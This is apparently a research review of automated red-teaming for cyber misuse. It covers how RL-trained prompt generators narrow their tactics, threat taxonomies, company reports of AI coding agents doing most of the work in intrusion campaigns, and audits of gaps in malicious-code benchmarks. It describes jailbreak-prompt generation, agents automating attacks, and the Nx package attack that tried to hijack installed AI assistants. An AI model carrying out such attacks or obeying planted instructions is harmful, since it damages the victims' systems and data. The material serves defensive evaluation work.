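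Prompt length accounts for part of the decline. The prompts grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and the embeddings of longer texts tend to be closer together. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, final retention was about 0.7 and all three intervals extended above 0.75, so a loss of around 30% is a safer estimate than 38%.

The prompts almost certainly narrowed somewhat during training. At the last update, they were less spread out than before training for 22, 24 and 24 of the 25 requests in the three runs. The share of pairs that were near-duplicates rose from between 0% and 5% to between 13% and 21%. An automatic classifier sorted the successful prompts into seven families of tactics, and one family grew from none of the untrained generator's 20 successes to 63% of the successes late in training. But the third run ended with four families in substantial use,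 so the generators did not all converge on a single tactic.

The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Tava trained the generator and the target together in every run. Without a comparison run in which the target stayed fixed, the experiment can't show how much of the narrowing came from the reward and how much from the training schedule.

The result also concerns only variety within a request. Tava supplied the 26 requests, and the generator wrote prompts for each one at every stage, so no topic could disappear even if the generator lost most of its variety. To learn whether generators miss topics, we need experiments in which the generator chooses what to ask about.

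### Generators that choose their own topics

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained a small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a classifier that scored the target model's responses for harm and recognized 11 categories of hazard. The generator could earn its reward in any category.

Judging by the sample prompts that Yun and colleagues published, three earlier training methods each produced prompts in a single category. REINFORCE, which rewards only success, repeatedly produced almost the same sentence about breaking into a network. A second method added a reward for novelty, measured by embeddings, and its prompts varied more in technical detail but were still all about attacking networks. The third used GFlowNets, which are trained to sample prompts in proportion to their reward rather than maximize it, and its samples were all about finding out where somebody lives.

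The novelty method and GFlowNets both had fairly high cosine distances between their prompts, so a developer who relied on that measure would have accepted a set about one subject. Two of the methods happened to converge on computer security, so the result might have looked like a set designed for that domain. But it would have covered only a small part of the field, one that was easy for the generator to produce prompts about and that nobody had chosen for its importance.

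Yun and colleagues therefore proposed a measure based on categories. It gives each pair of prompts a distance of 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 if they don't, then averages the distances, so a set about one subject scores 0. The measure exposes that failure much better than cosine distance does, but once a set covers several categories, adding more barely changes the score. Prompts spread evenly over six categories would score about 0.83, and over all 11, about 0.91. A list of the categories that have no prompts would be more useful to a developer than either number.

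The Active Attacks training method reduces the reward for repeating successful prompts. It periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts that have succeeded so far, then restarts the generator from its original state. The restarted generator receives little reward for those prompts, so it has to find different ones. The variety of prompts increased over about five of these cycles and then levelled off.

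The new method reached six of the 11 categories, a clear improvement on one, but five still have no prompts and one of the six is doubtful. Yun and colleagues give an example prompt from each category, and the one for "specialized advice" is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus. The classifier has a category for such questions, so the prompt counts toward the total even though a model that refused to answer it would be over-refusing.

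A second test gives stronger evidence that the new prompts differed in substance. Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target to refuse the GFlowNet prompts and another to refuse the Active Attacks prompts, then tried each set on the other copy. About 31% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the first copy, while only 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded against the second. The team reports this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio is large mostly because the denominator is close to zero. The 31% is more informative because it shows that a model that had learned to refuse one collapsed set remained vulnerable to a large share of prompts from a broader one.

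In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked at topic and style together. They made a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 prompt styles, and counted how many of the 154 cells a generator's prompts filled. They reported results for the same generator before and after reinforcement learning, so the study shows the effect of rewarding success unusually directly.

Before training with REINFORCE, the generator's prompts filled 60%, 69% and 73% of the grid's cells in tests on three target models. After training, they filled 58%, 58% and 68%. The total harmfulness score across the grid rose in all three cases, though only slightly in one. So the reward made the prompts more effective and, in at least two cases, narrower. The loss is modest compared with a collapse into a single category, perhaps because this generator had first learned from varied examples. The grid also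 combines topic and style, so an empty cell may mean that the generator dropped a style rather than a topic.

### Rewarding diversity as well

If a reward for success narrows the prompts, developers can also reward variety, but the results depend on what they count as variety. The novelty reward in Yun and colleagues' comparison used embeddings, and the generator satisfied it by varying the details of one subject. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GFlowNets filled 74% to 80% of the cells, well above REINFORCE but not far above the untrained generator.

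Wang and colleagues got much higher figures, filling 96% to 98% of the cells, by telling the generator which category and style to produce and rewarding it for doing so. They also divided the styles among four generators so that none had to learn them all. The high coverage is partly a matter of definition, since the team rewarded the generators for what it later measured, and one prompt is enough to fill a cell. The advantage held up when a different judge model relabelled the styles. Still, the method can only fill cells that someone has defined. The list of categories includes hacking as one of several examples under nonviolent crimes, and the only category specifically about software covers the abuse of tools that run code.

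In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) chose goals closer to the work of a coding model. The NVIDIA team argued that most reinforcement learning in this area relies on content-safety classifiers, which are trained on few examples of malware or stolen data. Training with such a classifier does little to push a generator toward those subjects. They therefore wrote a list of goals in advance and had a large model suggest specific examples of each goal and ways of phrasing the request. The generator, Qwen3-8B, then wrote prompts from these suggestions.

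Training raised the generator's success rate from 34% to 85% on goals it had practiced. Its successful prompts were slightly less varied, on average, than those of the untrained model. This drop in variety seems smaller than the one Tava found, perhaps because the supplied examples gave the generator a different starting point for each prompt. Among the trained generators, the more successful ones also wrote more varied prompts, so higher success doesn't always come with less variety. As in Tava's study, the team measured similarity among prompts for the same goal, and its list fixed the topics.

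They then added a reward for prompts that differed from a set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the generator's successful prompts became more varied than the untrained model's, and it did better on goals it had not practiced and slightly worse on those it had. But when they added the same reward to the configuration that had performed best without it, training broke down and the generator almost stopped producing prompts that worked. This differs from diversity collapse because the generator became ineffective rather than repetitive.

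Padmakumar and colleagues ran each configuration only once and always gave the two rewards equal weight, so we can't tell how common such failures are or whether a smaller weight would prevent them. The reward for prompts unlike the old ones also doesn't require the new prompts to differ from each other, so a generator could in principle earn it by repeating one unusual prompt. That did not happen in the successful run, but a developer using this kind of reward would need to check for it.

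A fixed list of goals did not guarantee that the prompts tested them. For some of the goals that the generator had not practiced, neither the trained nor the untrained version succeeded once. Padmakumar and colleagues traced this to the step that turned each goal into specific examples. For one goal, about leaking data through a particular feature of formatted text, the instructions had lost the detail that defined the threat, so the generator wrote prompts about something related. A tester who saw only the success rate of zero could have taken it as a sign that the target was safe, even though the prompts had not tested that threat.

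## What threats follow from a model's work in code, security or software supply chains?

To find out what a prompt set leaves out, a tester needs an independent list of threats. Security experts wrote the best-known public lists, MITRE ATT&CK, STRIDE and the OWASP Top 10s, to help people defend computer systems, not to predict what someone might ask a language model to do. Each list classifies something different. A tester can combine them, but then has to check the combined list against what people have used models for.

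### What the public lists classify

MITRE ATT&CK is a database of attackers' behavior, run by the American nonprofit MITRE. It sorts behavior into tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Version 18 has 14 tactics, from researching a target to damaging it. A tester could check a prompt set against these tactics to see which ones have no prompts.

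Such a check would still miss something important. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned from its model Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts had used Claude for all 14 ATT&CK tactics and 482 techniques. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, partly because the team searched summaries of each account's activity for the kind of techniques ATT&CK lists.

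The most dangerous account, which received the maximum risk score of 100, belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. What set it apart was an AI agent that chained techniques together and decided for itself what to do next, and ATT&CK has no entry for this behavior. A prompt set with one prompt for every technique could therefore cover all of ATT&CK without testing the behavior that most worried Guru and colleagues.

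STRIDE classifies what can go wrong in a system and is named after its six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have). Developers ask which of the six could happen to each part of a system. Because the method doesn't depend on past attacks, it also works for a product that nobody has attacked yet.

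In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to classify attacks on language models. They dropped two of its six categories, spoofing and repudiation, which they judged irrelevant to attacks made through a deployed model's input. Tests for supply chain threats should include spoofing, because posing as a trusted developer is an obvious way to get a harmful component accepted.

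OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes Top 10 lists of the most serious risks for particular types of product, such as web applications. The 2025 list for applications built on language models includes prompt injection (an outsider slipping instructions into material that the model reads), weaknesses in the supply chain, and excessive agency (giving a model more access or freedom than its job requires). The lists help developers find weaknesses in what they build, but they cover little of what a malicious customer might want from the finished product.

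The departing engineer from the first section wants a hidden way back into the company's systems. In ATT&CK, this is persistence, the tactic of keeping access, and in STRIDE it is tampering. In OWASP, it might be excessive agency, if the coding assistant can change the software without review. All three labels are correct, but they omit that the attacker is an employee and that the request looks like routine work.

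### Starting from threat profiles

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, fills in some of those details. It is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is still a draft. The current second draft takes account of comments from more than 70 experts on the first.

NIST recommends that developers write a list of "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model could help with each task, and the harm itself. Such a profile is a threat model as this report uses the term. NIST also advises developers to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and to write down why they think the list is complete enough.

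Next, they estimate how likely and how damaging each threat is, compared with what attackers can already do with other tools. They choose tests only after that, and they record which tasks test which profile. Most of the pipelines for generating harm prompts skip the first half of this procedure. CySecBench, for example, began with a list of attack terms rather than a list of attackers and their purposes.

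The whole chain of tasks in an attack matters because a model may contribute most to a task that is harmless in itself. NIST gives an example in which a model takes over a task that occupies 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more attacks in the same period (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). NIST warns that the real increase could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers. If the model's task were collecting public information about targets, a refusal test would probably not include it.

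NIST also recommends checking that tests cover the variety of real tasks. For instance, a model's skill at finding memory-handling errors in a program is weak evidence of its skill at finding design flaws in a login system. The advice is about tests of ability, but it applies equally to tests of refusals.

Many specialist models fall outside the guidance because it applies only to models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and were trained on broad data. People can also misuse smaller, domain-specific models, but a footnote puts those out of scope. A company that adapts a large model for coding can start from the original developer's list of threats, but one that trains a small security model from scratch has to make its own list, though it could follow the same steps.

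### Coding assistants and coding agents

The most obvious threat from a coding model is that it will write malware, which is also the use Guru and colleagues saw most often. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. About 65% had used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to weaken a target's defenses. Much of the demand was therefore for help keeping malware from being detected, and prompts that are only requests for a new virus don't test this.

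Software can do harm without looking like malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who worked alone to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. Claude also helped the activist build a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Most of the work on a search engine is ordinary programming. The harm came from the stolen data in it and its purpose, and a request to fix the ranking of results might mention neither.

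Coding agents add a second threat, because they can carry out an attack as well as write code for one. In a campaign disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organizations, including financial institutions and government agencies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points.

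By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting the same way of working among criminals, activists and other state-linked groups. A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly to gather intelligence on Ukraine and military drones. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents helped at every stage and repaired the group's malicious software without human involvement whenever security products began to detect it.

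Other companies describe a similar change, though at different speeds. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a cyber attacker and a scam network using AI to make their existing work more efficient, not to build new ways of working around it. A month later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in active use that relied on AI and could change its behavior while running. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI on an industrial scale, and the company's November announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift to autonomous attacks.

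These later stages of an attack are still a small part of what Guru and colleagues recorded. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference comes from the score itself, which counts how much the model contributed to the harm and how much damage resulted. Even so, a generator that writes the most typical request will tend to produce prompts about malware and leave out this rarer, more serious use.

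However, a model can contribute to serious damage without working autonomously. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Tests of a coding agent therefore have to cover both hours of unsupervised work and small tasks done one at a time for someone who knows exactly what they want.

### Security models

Security models present a different problem because most of their legitimate work would also be useful to an attacker. Defenders look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, write working exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and imitate intruders to see whether anyone notices. Oathout and colleagues, who test models for Scale AI, give the example of a port scanner, which finds openings in a network that a security team would want to close and a criminal would want to use. NIST makes the same point about requests to find flaws in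 code, which could come from the program's developer or from someone impersonating them.

One of Anthropic's cases shows how little may separate the two kinds of user. A group of Chinese-speaking operators ran a continuous research program to find unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. Two of them were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company. In a single month, one part of the program produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities. A company testing its own products would also want that result. But this group also targeted about fifty organizations, took student records from an education company and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

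Many companies pay rewards to people who report flaws in their systems. Another attacker, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, some of the same research could have served both an honest report and a crime, and a request for a model to examine the system would have looked the same either way.

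Attackers also want exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about. In May 2026, Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with such an exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit. Even if there was no damage, the plan was serious enough that exploit development should be listed separately from the search for vulnerabilities.

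### Software supply chains

Developers download many of their outside components from public registries as packages, which are bundles of reusable code. A build system then assembles the packages and the developers' own code into a finished product, and an update service delivers new versions to customers. An attacker can tamper with any of these. With coding agents, the supply chain also includes extensions that give an agent new instructions, tools or connections to other services.

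A model can be involved in two ways. It can help an attacker prepare the tampered component, or it can be the means by which the component reaches a victim, as when a coding agent installs a package or loads an extension for an honest user. In the second case, the person using the model hasn't asked for anything harmful. (A model can also recommend a package that doesn't exist, a problem that needs no attacker at the start.)

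Two incidents in 2025 involved AI coding tools. In July, an outsider inserted destructive instructions into an official release of the Amazon Q coding assistant's extension for a popular code editor, apparently to expose weak security at Amazon. Amazon said the release had not affected any customer's resources. In August, unknown attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Their code searched for developers' passwords and access keys, and tried to use AI assistants already installed on the victims' machines to help. The attack exposed more than a thousand of these credentials.

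The Nx attackers sent a harmful request to a coding assistant through someone else's computer, so to the assistant it would have appeared to come from the computer's owner. A test limited to malicious customers would not include this case.

Anthropic's report uses "supply chain" more broadly, and most of its supply chain cases involve companies that store data for other companies, not tampered code. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attack on another provider yielded data from thousands of customer organizations. Both attackers wanted data to sell or to use for extortion. Anthropic mentions interference with build systems as one way intruders extended their access, but none of its cyber cases involves a poisoned package in a public registry.

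The report's closest parallel to tampering is counterfeit software. Criminals set up websites offering cheap access to leading AI models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of coding tools, including Claude Code. The fake tools stole the visitors' account credentials, which the criminals sold to other resellers. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google had also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services, so the problem affects more than one company.

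When testing a security model that gives trusted customers wider access, a developer also has to consider that an attacker may be using a trusted customer's account. One group used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. Another, a Russian-speaking group that had previously extorted hotel-booking and payment companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased version of Claude. It failed, but it obtained one AI company's keys to several providers' models.

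### What company reports can and can't show

The company reports are good evidence that a threat exists. If Anthropic has banned an account for using Claude to sort stolen data, a tester doesn't have to argue that somebody might try it. The reports are also useful for writing threat profiles because they give details of purpose and damage that ATT&CK and STRIDE leave out.

These sources are much weaker evidence of how common each threat is. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were a subset of those that Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough detail to classify their activity. In 80% of them, the user had misused Claude Code. Most attackers may prefer coding agents, but an agent's session probably also leaves more detail than a short chat, which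 would make such accounts more likely to be selected.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but accept that better detection may have contributed. A company can count only the misuse it finds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as its own detection tools and staff, outside partners and public information. If the tools recognize malware more easily than a series of innocent-looking commands, malware will seem more common than it is.

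A threat list based on company reports also depends on what each company chooses to publish. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, covert influence campaigns and the targeting of individuals. A tester who used only that report would have almost nothing on malicious code, but Anthropic's report contains a great deal. The difference could come from the companies' users, detection or editorial choices.

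No single company sees a whole operation, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Part of an attack may look harmless on one service because the incriminating part took place on another. Attackers switching to other tools after breaking in might explain why few accounts used Claude inside a victim's network.

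Models that people run on their own computers are the largest gap, because their developers normally can't see how anyone uses them. Attackers have some reason to prefer these models. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The test measured how readily the models answer, not how often criminals use them, but it is a reason not to treat a threat as rare just because the large companies seldom report it.

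A documented case is a good reason to include a category in a threat list, but a category may belong there even without one. For example, a list based only on Anthropic's cyber cases would omit package tampering, although the Nx attack had already happened.

### Which threats fit in a single request?

Most harm prompts are single written messages. A threat fits this format if one message can contain enough of it for the model's refusal or compliance to be informative. The table combines the public lists with the observed cases and judges whether each category fits. "Partly" means a message can express part of the threat but not the part that makes it dangerous or recognizable.

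| Threat category | Can a single written request express it? |
|---|---|
| Writing new malicious software | Yes |
| Disguising or repairing existing malicious software | Partly. The tester has to supply the software as well as the request. |
| Building ordinary-looking software for a harmful purpose | Partly. The purpose may never appear in the request. |
| Carrying out an intrusion step by step | No. Each step depends on the results of the last, and the model needs tools and a system to act on. |
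| Sorting and searching stolen data | Partly. The request may not reveal where the data came from. |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Yes, but a defender could send the same request. |
| Developing exploits | Yes, with the same difficulty unless the request names a victim. |
| Tampering with a package | Partly. A model can write the harmful code on request, but getting it into a trusted package takes further actions. |
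| Tampering with a build system or update | Partly. The change may look like routine maintenance without the surrounding project. |
| Creating a harmful agent extension | Yes |
| Loading a tampered package or extension for an honest user | No. The user's request is harmless, and the harm comes from the component. |
| Misusing a model through a stolen account or a victim's machine | No. The request can be identical to a legitimate one, and only the sender differs. |

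## How much of the threat list do public prompt sets cover?

Public prompt sets cover familiar kinds of malware well but barely cover attacks on the software supply chain. Their overall coverage is harder to express as a percentage, because the figure depends on which threat list a researcher uses and how they weight each entry.

### Thirteen sets about malicious code

The most detailed comparison is Young and Moody's review. They screened about 370 records and references and kept 13 prompt sets, released between July 2023 and October 2025. Some sets sort their prompts into categories, and others have no formal scheme. Young and Moody merged these schemes into one list of 22 categories, then estimated how many prompts each set has in each.

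Six categories appear in at least seven of the sets: backdoors and similar programs that give an attacker hidden access, information theft, network attacks, spyware, ransomware (grouped with programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency), and phishing. Together they account for several thousand prompts. Young and Moody suggest that these threats are the easiest to find in public reports and to express in a single request. Malware development was also the misuse that Guru and colleagues saw most often in practice, so a set about malicious code should contain many prompts like these.

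Four categories each appear in only one or two sets: firmware (the software built into a device), hardware, embedded and internet-connected devices, and supply chains. Only the set described in *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has prompts in all four. Young and Moody estimate that it has about 50 prompts on firmware, 40 on hardware, 60 on devices and 60 on supply chains.

Supply chains account for 60 of ASTRA's 1,995 prompts, or about 3%, while backdoors and similar programs account for about 15%. A model that complied with every supply-chain prompt and declined everything else would have a 97% refusal rate on ASTRA. Sixty prompts are also few for a category this broad. If they were split evenly among tampered packages, build systems, updates and agent extensions, each threat would have 15 prompts, and a single changed response would move its refusal rate by almost seven percentage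 points.

Persistence, the departing engineer's aim, appears in five sets but makes up a small part of each. One of the five is probably CyberSecEval, a series of tests from Meta whose first version has 100 prompts for each of ten ATT&CK tactics, including persistence. That version has no prompts for the other four of ATT&CK's current 14 tactics, one of which is initial access, which includes supply chain compromise.

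### Fewer ideas than prompts

Three of the sets show how much a prompt count can overstate the number of different threats.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) builds its prompts from real malicious code. The researchers searched GitHub for popular projects about malware and collected 392. ChatGPT-3.5 summarized what the code did, then two of the researchers checked the summaries, removed duplicates and arrived at 182 requests for similar code. Another 100 prompts combine some of those requests with known tricks for getting around refusals. The remaining 191 supply a piece of malicious code and ask the model to finish it or translate it into another programming language.

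RMCBench's 473 prompts fall into ten named kinds of malicious code, such as worms, rootkits and phishing, plus an "other" category. None of the ten is about supply chains. This may be because the benchmark drew on a search limited to GitHub projects with at least 200 stars, which favors malware that people openly study and share. A tampered package works only if nobody notices it, so it is unlikely to become a popular project.

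*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests coding agents by asking them to run risky code or take a risky action in an isolated environment. Scripts then check what happened, for example whether a file is gone. The 25 scenarios come from earlier tests of agents and a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The team wrote an example of each scenario by hand, had two language models write variations, and kept 30 cases per scenario, for a total of 750 distinct cases. The advertised total of 4,050 comes from restating these cases in a second programming language and in ordinary English. A separate part of RedCode has 160 prompts that ask for malware from eight families.

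Young and Moody say RedCode has a domain about software dependencies, the outside components that a program needs. But none of the eight domains that Guo and colleagues list has that name. The closest match is a scenario in which the agent installs an unofficial version of a popular package. That is one of 25 distinct scenarios, or 4%.

MalwareBench has the largest gap between its number of prompts and its number of distinct requests. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, had experts write 320 requests by hand, then reworked each one with 11 known methods of getting around refusals, for a total of 3,520 prompts. The requests fall into six domains, based on whether the user wants to knock a service offline, spread a program, steal information, gain privileged access, misuse a computer's resources or destroy a system. These domains are divided into 29 narrower categories.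 The team acknowledges that the 320 requests cover only part of what people actually ask for. Reworking them doesn't widen that coverage.

The sets also share material. According to Young and Moody, JAWS-Bench, a test of coding agents, reuses RMCBench's 182 requests, and JailbreakBench takes some of its material from AdvBench and HarmBench. A category can therefore appear in seven sets without seven teams having independently thought it was important.

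### How far to trust the counts

Four of the sets, including AdvBench and RedCode, don't publish a breakdown by kind of malware. For these, Young and Moody assumed that the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, which can overstate coverage. If a set had 100 prompts, all about phishing, an even spread over five categories would count 20 prompts in each of the four categories where the set has none.

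They also relied on the sets' own labels instead of reading and re-sorting the prompts. This matters for CySecBench, where the review puts the number of hardware prompts at about 400, but Wahréus and colleagues report 1,184, along with 1,099 about connected devices and 934 about industrial control systems. The review lists flaws in cryptographic software as thinly covered outside the later versions of CyberSecEval, yet CySecBench has 1,143 prompts about cryptographic attacks, and several of the topics it lists are such flaws. CySecBench also includes firmware attacks under hardware and connected devices, so ASTRA isn't the first set with prompts on the subject, though it may be the first with a category called firmware.

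Coverage is therefore thin in two different ways. There are plenty of prompts about hardware and connected devices, but nearly all of them are in CySecBench, so a developer who uses almost any other set won't have them. There are few prompts about supply chains in any set.

The search for prompt sets ended on May 6, 2026, and missed ASTRA, which had been public since August 2025. The review includes ASTRA only because its lead author emailed Young and Moody on May 10. Without ASTRA, the review would have had no set with a firmware category and only RedCode for supply chains. Another overlooked set could change the results as much. The newest set in the review is also more than a year old, so the review doesn't show whether developers have since filled the gaps.

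### The sets against observed threats

The 22 categories come mostly from the sets' own labels, so they are useful for comparing the sets but less useful for finding threats that all the sets omit. Threat categories drawn from public lists and company reports are better for finding those omissions. The table below compares these threat categories with the published descriptions of the 13 sets. Nobody has sorted the prompts by these categories, so the sets may contain a few relevant prompts where the table lists none.

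| Threat category | What the 13 sets offer |
|---|---|
| Writing new malicious software | Thousands of prompts, in most of the sets |
| Disguising or repairing existing malicious software | 741 prompts about evading detection in CySecBench, and 191 in RMCBench that supply malicious code |
| Building ordinary-looking software for a harmful purpose | No category of its own |
| Carrying out an intrusion step by step | A simulated ransomware attack in the third version of CyberSecEval |
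| Sorting and searching stolen data | No category of its own. Many prompts are about stealing data, but not about what happens next. |
| Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Small exercises in the second version of CyberSecEval, and an RMCBench category for exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Tampering with a package, build system or update | About 60 prompts in ASTRA, and a few in CySecBench |
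| Creating a harmful agent extension | No category of its own. The nearest is attacks on AI systems, which is thin. |
| Loading a tampered package or extension for an honest user | One scenario in RedCode |
| Misusing a model through a stolen account or a victim's machine | None, and a prompt alone could not test it |

Only the top row has deep coverage across many sets. Some of the most worrying cases in Anthropic's reports, such as the Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organizations, belong to rows with one test or none.

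The format of the prompts is part of the reason, because most of the sets can't represent a step-by-step intrusion. By Young and Moody's count, ten of the 13 sets use only single-turn requests, where the user sends one message and the model responds once. The exceptions are MOCHA, which includes longer conversations, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench, in which an agent takes several steps. Young and Moody count CyberSecEval as single-turn even though its simulated ransomware attack has many steps, so nine might be a fairer figure.

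Young and Moody distinguish categories that have few prompts because nobody has written them from those that have few because a written request is the wrong test. Firmware attacks, for example, usually require a copy of the device's software and equipment to run it on, which a short message can't supply. More prompts about tampered packages, however, would help cover the part of that threat that a request can express.

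### One audit, several percentages

In a separate audit published the same month, Iyer and colleagues concluded that six well-known benchmarks cover at most 25% of the ways to attack a language model, but the same data also support a figure of about 80%.

The team began with 932 papers on attacks against language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks and organized under 507 types. None of the papers described an example of 106 of these types, which the team added from other literature or its own reasoning about threats. The team then sorted the 507 types into a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are attackers' possible goals: harmful output, control of the model's tools, private information, or disruption of the service. The six columns are the defenses that an attack gets around, such as an input filter or the model's training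 to refuse.

HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output and two only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test whether outside material can hijack an agent, cover two more. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, a similar set, add no new cells, so the total is six out of 24. No benchmark tests attacks that disrupt the service, for example by making a model generate far more text than needed, which can be expensive for whoever pays for it.

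The table in Iyer and colleagues' paper puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, so these two agent benchmarks duplicate each other's coverage, at least at this level of detail. HarmBench shares no cells with either, but the paper says that all three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

The coverage figure changes a great deal with the unit of counting:

| What counts as one unit | Covered | Total | Coverage |
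|---|---|---|---|
| A cell, if a benchmark covers it fully | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| A cell, if a benchmark covers it at least partly | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| An attack type, if it is in a fully covered cell | 278 | 507 | 55% |
| A goal (row), if a benchmark covers any of its cells | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| An attack type, if it is in any covered cell | 409 | 507 | 81% |

The last figure is high because researchers have written most about the attacks that benchmarks already test. The row for harmful output alone holds 377 of the 507 types. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% because they think weighting by attack types treats the attention researchers give a threat as a measure of its importance. This objection is reasonable, but counting cells gives equal weight to a cell with 125 attack types and a cell with one, and there is no reason to think the two are equally dangerous.

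The 81% also overstates how much the benchmarks test, because it includes every attack type in a covered cell, whether or not a benchmark tests it. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods by the team's count, and the four cells it covers hold 364 types. Even if each method were a different type, HarmBench would test only about 5% of them.

The coverage percentages also depend on which cell of the grid each attack type is assigned to. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether outside material can cause a model to leak private information, yet the grid lists no attack types in that cell, so the team must have put those attacks in another one. When two experts independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86%, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini on 80.5% of a sample of 200. These disagreements affect the percentages based on attack types more than those based on cells, because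 the team matched benchmarks to cells by reading the benchmarks' documentation.

None of the five percentages measures coverage of harms, because the grid classifies attacks by how they work, not by what the attacker wants the output for. A request for malicious code goes in the row for harmful output, whether the code is a keylogger or a tampered update. A set of 500 phishing prompts could therefore occupy the same cells as 500 prompts spread over every threat a coding model faces. A developer can't use the 25% to argue that public sets miss most cyber threats, or the 81% to argue that they include most of them.

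A more useful denominator would be the developer's own list of threats, weighted by expected damage, as NIST's procedure implies. If a company lists ten threats and expects supply-chain tampering to cause half of the total damage, a prompt set that tests only the other nine covers 90% of the threats but only 50% of the damage. The weights would be rough guesses, but usually better guesses than equal weights.

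### What general sets emphasize

General prompt sets also differ from one another. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five of them: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, a set from the company Gretel, and AILuminate. They turned the prompts into embeddings, compressed these to two dimensions, and clustered them. Six clusters gave the clearest separation. GPT-4 then named each cluster based on four of its prompts.

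The prompt sets covered harms unevenly. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a developer who used only one of them would test heavily for a harm that the set's name doesn't suggest. The five labels that Bennion and colleagues identify as most distinct are hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning, none of which is about code or computer security.

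The general sets may still include prompts about cyber misuse. AILuminate, for example, includes cybercrime among its nonviolent crimes. With only six clusters, a few prompts about hacking would probably end up under criminal planning. The result suggests that these sets have too few cyber misuse prompts to form their own cluster. It doesn't show that the topic is missing, because a method that groups existing prompts can't identify absent topics.

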